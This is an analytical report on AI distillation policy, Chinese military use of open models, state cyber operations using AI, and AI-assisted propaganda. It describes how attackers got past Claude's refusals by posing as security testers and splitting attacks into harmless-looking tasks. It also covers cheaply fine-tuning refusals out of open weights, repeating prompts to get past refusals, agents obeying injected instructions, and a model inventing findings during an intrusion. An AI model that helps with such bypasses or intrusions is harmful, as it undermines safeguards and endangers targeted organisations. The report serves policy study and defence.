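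Supporters hoped to attach the Model Theft Act to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Act.

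Adding a Chinese AI developer to the Entity List might hurt it less than expected. Chinese developers already need licences for the best American chips, and the Commerce Department has long held that using software over the internet is not an export, so a listing would not clearly cover Claude's answers. It would still cut off other American technology and make cloud companies and suppliers nervous about dealing with the company. Freezing the company's assets would go much further, because it could disrupt payments and hosting. It could also harm American businesses that have built products on the company's open-weight models.

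Other proposals target the users of Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this adoption a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, while building up American open models. Such a ban would be a poorly targeted punishment for copying, because an American company that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own computers may pay Moonshot nothing. The ban would mostly hurt the American company.

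Section 1651 could have odder results, because it covers models substantially derived from Chinese ones, including by distillation. For example, the Pentagon might have to give up Nvidia's latest Nemotron models if Lambert is right about how much they draw on Chinese ones.

### Is a law against copying worth it?

IAPS argues that companies can't solve the problem alone, because they can't impose serious penalties on copyists. Resellers earn more as copying grows, and no single company can see or shut down their networks. IAPS recommends using the Entity List, along with sanctions under a 2022 law against trade-secret theft, which the government first used in February 2026. That law also covers anyone who significantly supports a theft, so it might apply to the resellers. But it covers only trade secrets, so using it against copyists would again depend on the novel legal interpretation. IAPS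 wants Congress to settle the matter by stating in the Model Theft Act that the copyists have engaged in activity connected to trade-secret theft.

Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, went further. He told CyberScoop he fears that China will stay six to 12 months behind the United States while spending 5 to 10% as much, then overtake it once American companies run into financial trouble. His figures imply that copying makes development 10 to 20 times cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that distillation cuts the computing power needed by several times, but probably not by ten, so Harrigan's fear rests on a high estimate of what distillation saves.

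Toner thinks a narrow campaign against distillation could do more harm than good. It would take investigators' time away from Chinese hackers who use the same American models, and companies that restrict their services too tightly would lose honest customers. It also isn't clear how far distillation can be prevented. She prefers measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence, watching for misuse and improving the companies' own cybersecurity. IAPS also supports sharing intelligence, so its main disagreement with Toner is over sanctions.

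Lambert worries that a vague law would hurt academics and small companies more than the Chinese developers. Academics routinely distil commercial models for research, and Toner says people largely accept this as long as the academics aren't building a competing product. A Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), describes a related objection from some experts, who say the Model Theft Act relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can rewrite whenever it likes. These experts want the law to punish only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to require the government to publish a summary of its evidence against everyone on the list.

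That narrower definition would protect most of the people Lambert is worried about, and it targets the conduct that is hardest to defend. It could miss people who buy conversation data, because they may not have used a fake account themselves. Congress would probably do better to accept that gap, because a law broad enough to close it would also cover much ordinary research.

The companies' own defences may reduce the pressure for a law. Zhou reads public comments by David Sacks as suggesting that the government has less reason to intervene in open models if those defences work.

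### Talks with Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed copying at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Reuters reported in November. Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, said it was open to acting against genuine theft and made no concrete commitments. That offer requires very little of Beijing while American law has not settled whether copying is theft.

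By September the tone was harsher, and China's Commerce Ministry responded to the American agencies' advisory by threatening countermeasures. Adding DeepSeek or Moonshot to the Entity List would be an obvious test of whether China would follow through.

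## How copied and open models reach armies and security services

Much of the case for punishing unauthorised distillation concerns who ends up with the results. When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026, it warned that foreign companies could feed capabilities taken from Claude into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. It did not name a system that contained any. For copying to arm a state in this way, four things have to be true:

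1. A state body uses the model.
2. The model gives that body uplift, meaning that it can do something it couldn't do without the model, or do it much better.
3. The uplift depends on ability close to the frontier, so that an older or smaller model would not have been enough.
4. Copying supplied that ability. If the state could have got it by using an American model directly, by downloading published weights or from Chinese developers' own work, stopping the copying would change little.

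The second and third depend heavily on the task, because translating a manual requires a much less capable model than hacking into a power company. The public evidence about armies is mainly about the first and the last, and almost all of it concerns China.

### What the Chinese army has asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) openly advertises many of its purchases. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

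The army wanted AI for a wide range of tasks, including recognising submarines from sonar data, working out the orbits of satellites, predicting social unrest from news reports and translating Ukrainian documents. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the requests were aimed at American strengths, especially at sea and in space. None was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the army was trying out prototypes.

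A request shows what the army wanted, but not whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they could not see classified purchases. They did not count the requests by type of AI, because many were too vague or covered several types. The documents have since gone offline and the study does not cite them individually, so its findings are hard for outsiders to check.

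In the debate about copying, IAPS cites the study as evidence that the army is seeking DeepSeek's models, and the study does mention such requests. But much of what the army wanted has little to do with language models. Training on Claude's answers would not directly help a system recognise a submarine by its sound, though a model trained that way might help engineers write the system's software. The requests in the study also end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

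Later requests are more useful because they name particular models. The table draws on McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and on IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which reports what two US House committees found in military purchasing records.

| Date | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Work on a military office network |
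| May 2025 | "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B | Research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, writing documents, analysing flight paths, comparing images |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Development work for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models | Building software and AI agents on an internal network |
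| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Writing medical records and assisting with clinical decisions |

Other requests called for DeepSeek to be used in controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and in a range where soldiers practise cyberattacks. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the army had used the model.

There is some evidence that the army has done more than request tools based on DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that several defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces by October 2025, and that dozens of military documents had called for DeepSeek-based tools over the previous six months. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cited Jamestown for the claim that the army had begun using DeepSeek in military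 hospitals and in units that plan for mobilisation. The first link therefore holds for DeepSeek, although neither reported use is in combat.

In October 2026 SCSP separated DeepSeek and Qwen, which had documented state use and research, from Moonshot and MiniMax, which had only indirect ties to the state. The House committees' findings, published three weeks later, complicate this a little, because the May 2026 request names Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models alongside the other two. But the army only asked for a system that could work with all four, so SCSP's distinction still fairly describes the evidence for actual use.

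The most direct contact the committees reported was with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. People associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and the company. The published report does not describe what the visitors discussed, so they could have been commissioning a hacking tool or watching a sales demonstration. The committees may know more, because the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published jointly with the select committee, has a classified annex.

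### Civilian models in military hands

China's state defence companies have struggled to build AI, so the army increasingly looks to civilian suppliers. Beijing encourages this through a strategy called military-civil fusion. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. Eleven of the fifteen most successful were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence links, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations with two or more contracts were newer suppliers with no declared state ownership.

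Open weights reduce the need for a formal arrangement with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash both used Chinese models, but told the House committees that they had not paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A Chinese army unit can likewise hire a contractor to install DeepSeek on its own servers without the company's agreement or knowledge. A military request that names DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that the company is working for the army.

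McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial developers, not the government, build China's most capable models. They conclude that the army benefits when those companies improve, and that restricting the companies' chips would eventually slow the army too. That seems right for future frontier models. Chip restrictions matter less for many of the requests in the table, because a model with 32 or 70 billion parameters was already well short of the frontier in May 2025. The laboratory that wanted those two models also asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s. It could not legally import them, but sixteen chips are much easier to smuggle than the thousands needed to train a frontier model.

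An army that has good models may not be able to use them well. In 2024 CSET reported that Chinese defence experts worried about collecting and managing military data, maintaining communications in an intense war and building AI systems that soldiers could trust. A better chatbot doesn't solve any of these problems by itself. However, Probasco and colleagues note that the Chinese army hopes AI will compensate for weaknesses it sees in its own officers, and a stronger language model might give them better advice on decisions.

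### When military researchers do the copying

Some researchers with military links have distilled American models themselves. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. In the clearest case, members of a PLA unit used GPT-3.5 as the teacher for smaller models that summarise computer code. They reported "no significant differences" between the summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Cheung thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, the branch that operates China's missiles.

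Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They asked OpenAI's InstructGPT for eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They wrote that this greatly improved their own model.

These cases satisfy the fourth link, because the researchers said which American model they had used and what they had taken from it. The third link is weaker. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in January 2022 and GPT-3.5 later that year, but by the time the code paper came out in 2025, the same unit could have downloaded R1, which is far better at programming, for free.

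Cheung points out that Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so the papers describe experiments on American models from 2023 and 2024. He says they show the minimum of Chinese capabilities, which is reasonable, since an army is unlikely to publish its best work. Newer copying may exist, but his argument doesn't establish how much of it there is or whether it produced anything useful.

Some of the other papers are weaker evidence than Cheung suggests. He cites one from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation from the teacher's owner, but its title describes planting a backdoor through federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model together. The attacker uses distillation to disguise a tampered model, which has no obvious connection to copying Claude. A survey from the Army Engineering University concerns using distillation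 to make small, fast tools for breaking other models' safeguards. That is a security problem, but a different one from acquiring a teacher's general abilities.

Reuters reached similar conclusions a day after Jamestown. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had used outputs from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The two accounts are not independent, because the review included research that Jamestown had shared with Reuters (*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026).

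The same article explains why a military laboratory would distil a model. The student model can be small and specialised, and can run locally without the computing power a frontier system needs. An army also has good reason not to send its secrets to an American company, and it can avoid doing so by asking GPT-3.5 about ordinary code and then using the student on military code.

### Did copying make the difference?

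The army mostly can't use American models directly for the systems in these requests, because it prefers isolated networks, and Claude and GPT run on their owners' servers. It needs weights it can install, which are available for the best Chinese models. SCSP found that the documented cases of government use cluster in 2025 and 2026, after R1 came out. R1 was very capable and free to download, and either quality would have attracted officials regardless of how DeepSeek had trained it.

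A single model can draw on both American and Chinese work. The "DeepSeek-70B" that one laboratory asked for was probably a version of Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. R1 may in turn have been trained on answers from GPT models, as the American agencies allege. Closing every fake account at OpenAI might have made R1 somewhat worse, but it would not have kept Llama out of a Chinese military laboratory.

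The American agencies accuse Z.AI, which makes GLM, of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Neither model existed when the army asked for GLM in October 2024. Z.AI may have copied earlier models too, but the copying the agencies describe cannot explain why the army wanted GLM then.

If Chinese developers had never had access to answers from American models, China's army would still have Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, but probably in weaker versions or later. The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which one source partly blamed on defences against distillation, gives a rough idea of what copying adds. A military hospital would hardly notice a wait of a month or two for better medical records, but a hacking unit might if the new model could find vulnerabilities before defenders repaired them.

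SCSP diagrams the whole route, from an American API through a reseller to a Chinese model and then into state systems. It describes the diagram as an illustration of the mechanism, not a chain it has traced for every model. The best-documented chains so far end in small research models like the code summariser. For the stronger models that the army now wants, the Chinese developers' copying and the army's demand are both well documented, but how much the copying helps meet that demand is not.

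### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic also argues that models built through unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Cheung writes more cautiously that they "may not". Neither tested a copied model against its teacher, but there are good reasons to expect copies to lose much of this protection.

Some safeguards run separately from the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and the monitoring that leads Anthropic to close accounts. Training another model on Claude's answers does not copy these safeguards.

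Refusals are different because the teacher model writes them, so a student model can imitate them. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that students trained on ChatGPT's conversations became less toxic and learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. But those conversations came from ordinary users and covered all kinds of subjects. A developer that wants better programming asks mostly about programming, so Claude's answers will contain few refusals. The developer will usually discard those, since they don't solve the problem. The student could then learn to program without learning which requests to refuse.

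A student model's developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training with no company monitoring them. They can use the same method, supervised fine-tuning, on examples that pair harmful requests with helpful answers. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about two hours on one rented H100, for a total of around $4. Preparing good examples would cost more than the training.

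The main official tests of safeguards on Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, including the jailbreak test of R1 that Anthropic cites. The Center also found that agents built on the same version of R1 were on average 12 times as likely as American agents to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. An enemy could exploit this weakness against an army that adopts the model by hiding such instructions in documents the agent reads. Both tests show that DeepSeek's protections were poor, but not that distillation weakened them.

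Moonshot has since shown that a developer accused of copying can also add protections. It removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the number of tasks it failed, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Moonshot kept most of the improvement, probably because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming, which customers pay for.

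Removing material from the training data should last longer than a refusal, because a user can trick a model into breaking a rule but can't retrieve something it never learned. However, Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with a collection of attack code, which a military hacking unit would probably have, can train the model on what Moonshot left out.

For a state that can train its own models, the loss of safeguards matters much less than Anthropic implies in its warning. The Chinese government can have a model built without refusals, so it doesn't need to strip them from a copy of Claude. Most of the army's requests, such as translating Ukrainian or filling in a medical record, wouldn't trigger a refusal anyway. The warning applies better to criminals and smaller states, which depend on models that other people have trained.

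Even a large state gains some secrecy when it moves from an American service to a model on its own network, because no American company can then notice the state preparing an attack and warn the target.

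## State cyber operations with AI

An American AI company may notice when a state's hackers use its model, which is how the best-documented case came to light. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude itself, not a model distilled from it, through accounts that Anthropic then closed.

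### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

The operators first had to get past Claude's refusals. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own.

A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote a report. A person decided whether to break in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the final choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

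In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to get from a first scan to a foothold inside the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could in principle supervise roughly 18 to 30 such jobs at once.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude invented findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, which must have used up some of the time they saved. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully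 autonomous attacks.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic did not explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state. Its report also lists no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other investigators could check against their own records. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups, describes the group more cautiously as "likely" connected to China.

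Woodward and Rogoyski recount that outside analysts also noted that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. What was new was how the group coordinated the tools and how many targets it could attack at once. Anthropic had written much the same, but it drew the more worrying conclusion that less experienced groups can copy a campaign like this if it needs no special tools.

The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how capable it was. With more people or more time, a well-funded group of human hackers could probably also have broken into a handful of the 30 organisations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the account, since it sells AI to defenders and ends its report by urging security teams to adopt AI. Still, it would gain little from inventing an incident in which spies fooled its own model.

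The group chose Claude, though it could have run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no American company would have seen the activity. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models of 2025 trailed the closed ones by six to ten months on hacking tests. The group may have thought the better model worth the risk of detection, or it may have found Claude Code convenient.

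The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic would not know if they did, so the public record probably overstates how much state hackers rely on American services.

### Russian spies and Chinese students

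Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time, the company published technical traces for several groups.

The clearest state case involves GTG-20006, a Russian group. Public reporting links it to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group, and Anthropic's evidence is consistent with that link. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system from one company, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

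The group's most important use of AI was to keep its malware hidden. Security companies normally hinder spies by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the spies to build new ones. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could now, "at least in theory", get around new defences faster than defenders can produce them.

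The group also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests' phones and computers. Microsoft had published its own report on this method in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source on the campaign.

The Chinese case, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it a sustained espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. They targeted about 50 organisations. They also ran an automated search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, which turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in one month.

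The operators also gathered public material on foreign armed forces, which Anthropic says matched the state's intelligence priorities. But Anthropic does not say that any government directed them, and it reports that all their hands-on intrusions were against victims inside China. That would be strange for a Chinese intelligence operation, so they may have been freelancers or students building a portfolio. The case still matters to state power because a government can hire people like this, and AI has made two undergraduates more useful to it than they would once have been.

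None of these operations used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The company credits its safeguards, which may well have helped, but Fable 5 was on sale for only part of the period.

### How far open models trail

A state can't be cut off from a model it runs on its own machines, so it matters how good open models are at hacking. The best open model AISI tested was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short tasks, it performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks, about as well as those released almost seven months earlier. The gap between open and closed models had narrowed since 2025.

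Open models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out the following month. AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it together and published the results a week later (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how close the model gets to a working attack on each. The most serious outcome is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20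 hours. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

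Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best, so a spy with a fake account would get less from them than the table suggests. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route to the goal. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

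The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would fit its much closer match to the American models in ordinary programming, the skill Moonshot was allegedly copying from Claude. Claude's answers to programming questions would contain few working attacks, partly because Anthropic tries to block them. But Moonshot may also not have trained K3 much on hacking. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did far better on a hacking test three months later. That test may not have been ExploitBench, so its score can't be compared with the American ones in the table. Still, July's results are a poor guide to what open models could do by December.

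*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is a second evaluation of K3, by the security company Irregular, which ran its own copy of the model. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, could do this. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge of hacking than with reliability over long, complicated work.

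How much a model's reliability matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a model succeeds against one weakly defended network in ten. A criminal who can profit from any network and tries 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. A spy who needs the files of one particular ministry will probably fail, and the failed attempt may alert the ministry. A cheap open model can therefore be good enough for extortion well before it is good enough for espionage, so intelligence services have more reason than criminals do to want the best model available.

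Closed models have also advanced. On 1 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the warning *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built, which had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had cautioned in the summer that its four-to-seven-month estimate could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April. The same caution applies to this latest jump.

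### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, and as late as early November, officials expected a wave of AI-assisted attacks that had not arrived. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing patches at record rates in September, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise to free software that lets AI agents carry out most of an intrusion. Security teams built it to test their own defences, but attackers combine it with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

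The NCSC found that every weakness the agents exploited was already familiar, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier.

ARTEX drew the most attention of these programs. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that the FBI warned about it on 13 November, after attackers had used it against numerous organisations since August. Officials did not connect ARTEX to any of the series of outages that hit American banks, airports and government networks at about the same time. Otto (2026) reported in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that the American cyber agency CISA published a guide to defending against such tools in early December, and that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts.

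In a broader warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the FBI said that attackers had been using AI since at least October against several kinds of critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement bodies. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The FBI did not identify the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

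These warnings are good evidence that AI has increased the number of attacks, but they contain little information about states. The FBI believes that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, but it does not estimate each group's share. It tells defenders to look for the word "artex" in an attacker's network traffic, among other signs. A careful intelligence service would be unlikely to leave that word in, so at least some of the attackers were probably amateurs.

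The warnings also do not show what distillation contributed to the attacks. The NCSC did not name the open models that attackers used. If the models were Chinese, their developers may have trained them partly on the outputs of American models, but nobody has traced an attack to a particular model and then to the outputs used to train it.

### Weaknesses in encryption

On the day of the FBI's warning, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies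 brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

The two companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful, but the NCSC, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. It too saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance.

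The ability to find weaknesses in encryption is the strongest reason so far for withholding a model. An intelligence service that found such a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret and use it to read other people's messages. Organisations can protect themselves by changing their encryption, but many need years to do so. Keeping the models private gives these organisations some time and rules out distillation.

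If open models lag by the four to seven months that AISI measured on hacking tests, they could find the same weaknesses between April and July 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching to new encryption standards. The comparison is rough, since results on hacking tests may be a poor guide to ability in the mathematics of encryption, and these models had not been released. The announcement also gives other researchers a reason to look for the weaknesses. Hostile states may already have stored encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and switching to new standards will not protect those messages.

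### Skilled states and weaker groups

Anthropic argues that AI has largely erased the difference between state hackers and everyone else (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). The company's best example is a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist used Claude for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14.

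On those numbers, the activist had a higher success rate than the Chinese group, which succeeded in only a handful of about 30 attempts, probably because a political party's website is easier to break into than a large technology company. The comparison shows how much one person can now do, but it does not show that an individual can match a state. A state can still spend months on a single target, keep quiet about what it finds and have analysts study what it steals. Its hackers also rarely have to worry about arrest at home.

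Anthropic acknowledges that its examples are the most notable cases, not typical ones. Mishcon de Reya reports on a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic studied. About 67% of them used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% used it to help them move between machines inside a victim's network, which matters a great deal in espionage.

Users' skill still affected what they got out of the models. In May 2026 the NCSC's technology chief attributed the growing danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. By November the agency was describing free tools that did much of the work for their users. The skill required probably fell during the year, though the tools still work best against organisations that have neglected basic security.

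Weaker groups therefore seem to gain more new abilities, while skilled states mainly gain capacity. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals. A spy agency that can attack 30 organisations with the staff it once needed for a few can also target small ministries or parts suppliers it would previously have ignored. The main exception is finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, where a better model could give even an expert team a new ability. Open models have also been furthest behind on this kind of task.

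### What defenders gain

The same models also help people repair software. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand repairs in a month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Attackers can't use a flaw once it is repaired, whichever model they have, so in the long run this should favour defenders.

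In the short run, a software patch protects only those who install it. It also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found criminals using Claude to exploit newly patched flaws before victims had updated. Many hospitals and factories can't update quickly because they would have to switch off equipment they depend on.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders can't use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's server by mistake, but a defender's agent that does so causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon does not consider autonomous defences mature enough to rely on.

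The gap between closed and open models gives defenders one advantage, because they can use the best American models months before anyone can download an equivalent. The June 2026 order briefly took that advantage away from many of them. Measures against distillation might lengthen this lead. If they set Chinese developers back by a month or two, as one source suggested had happened at Z.AI, a lead of four to seven months would grow by roughly 14 to 50 percent. The extra time would make little difference to a company that installs security patches within days, but it would matter more to a hospital or power station that needs months.

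## State disinformation with AI

It is much harder to tell whether propaganda has succeeded than whether a hacker has broken into a ministry's network. The fear that AI will help states deceive the public combines three claims: that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, makes it more persuasive, and helps it reach people. Even if AI made a state's propaganda much cheaper and more persuasive, the propaganda could still have almost no influence if it didn't reach people.

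### Cheaper production

The best evidence on cost comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) compared the site before and after its operators began using a language model. The researchers collected almost everything on the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles that appeared between April and November of that year.

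Until 20 September, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes. These included a comment that an article favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light, and a reference to the model as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

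After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active earlier period and covered a wider range of subjects, with more on crime, guns and foreign news. The researchers then asked 880 American adults to read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

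The model let the operators disguise plagiarized articles, translate Russian material and slant mainstream stories. It probably didn't save them much writing, since copying an article takes almost no effort even without AI. Leaked notes also show that the model scored articles by importance, which may have helped the operators choose what to publish. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, and they don't know what the site cost to run.

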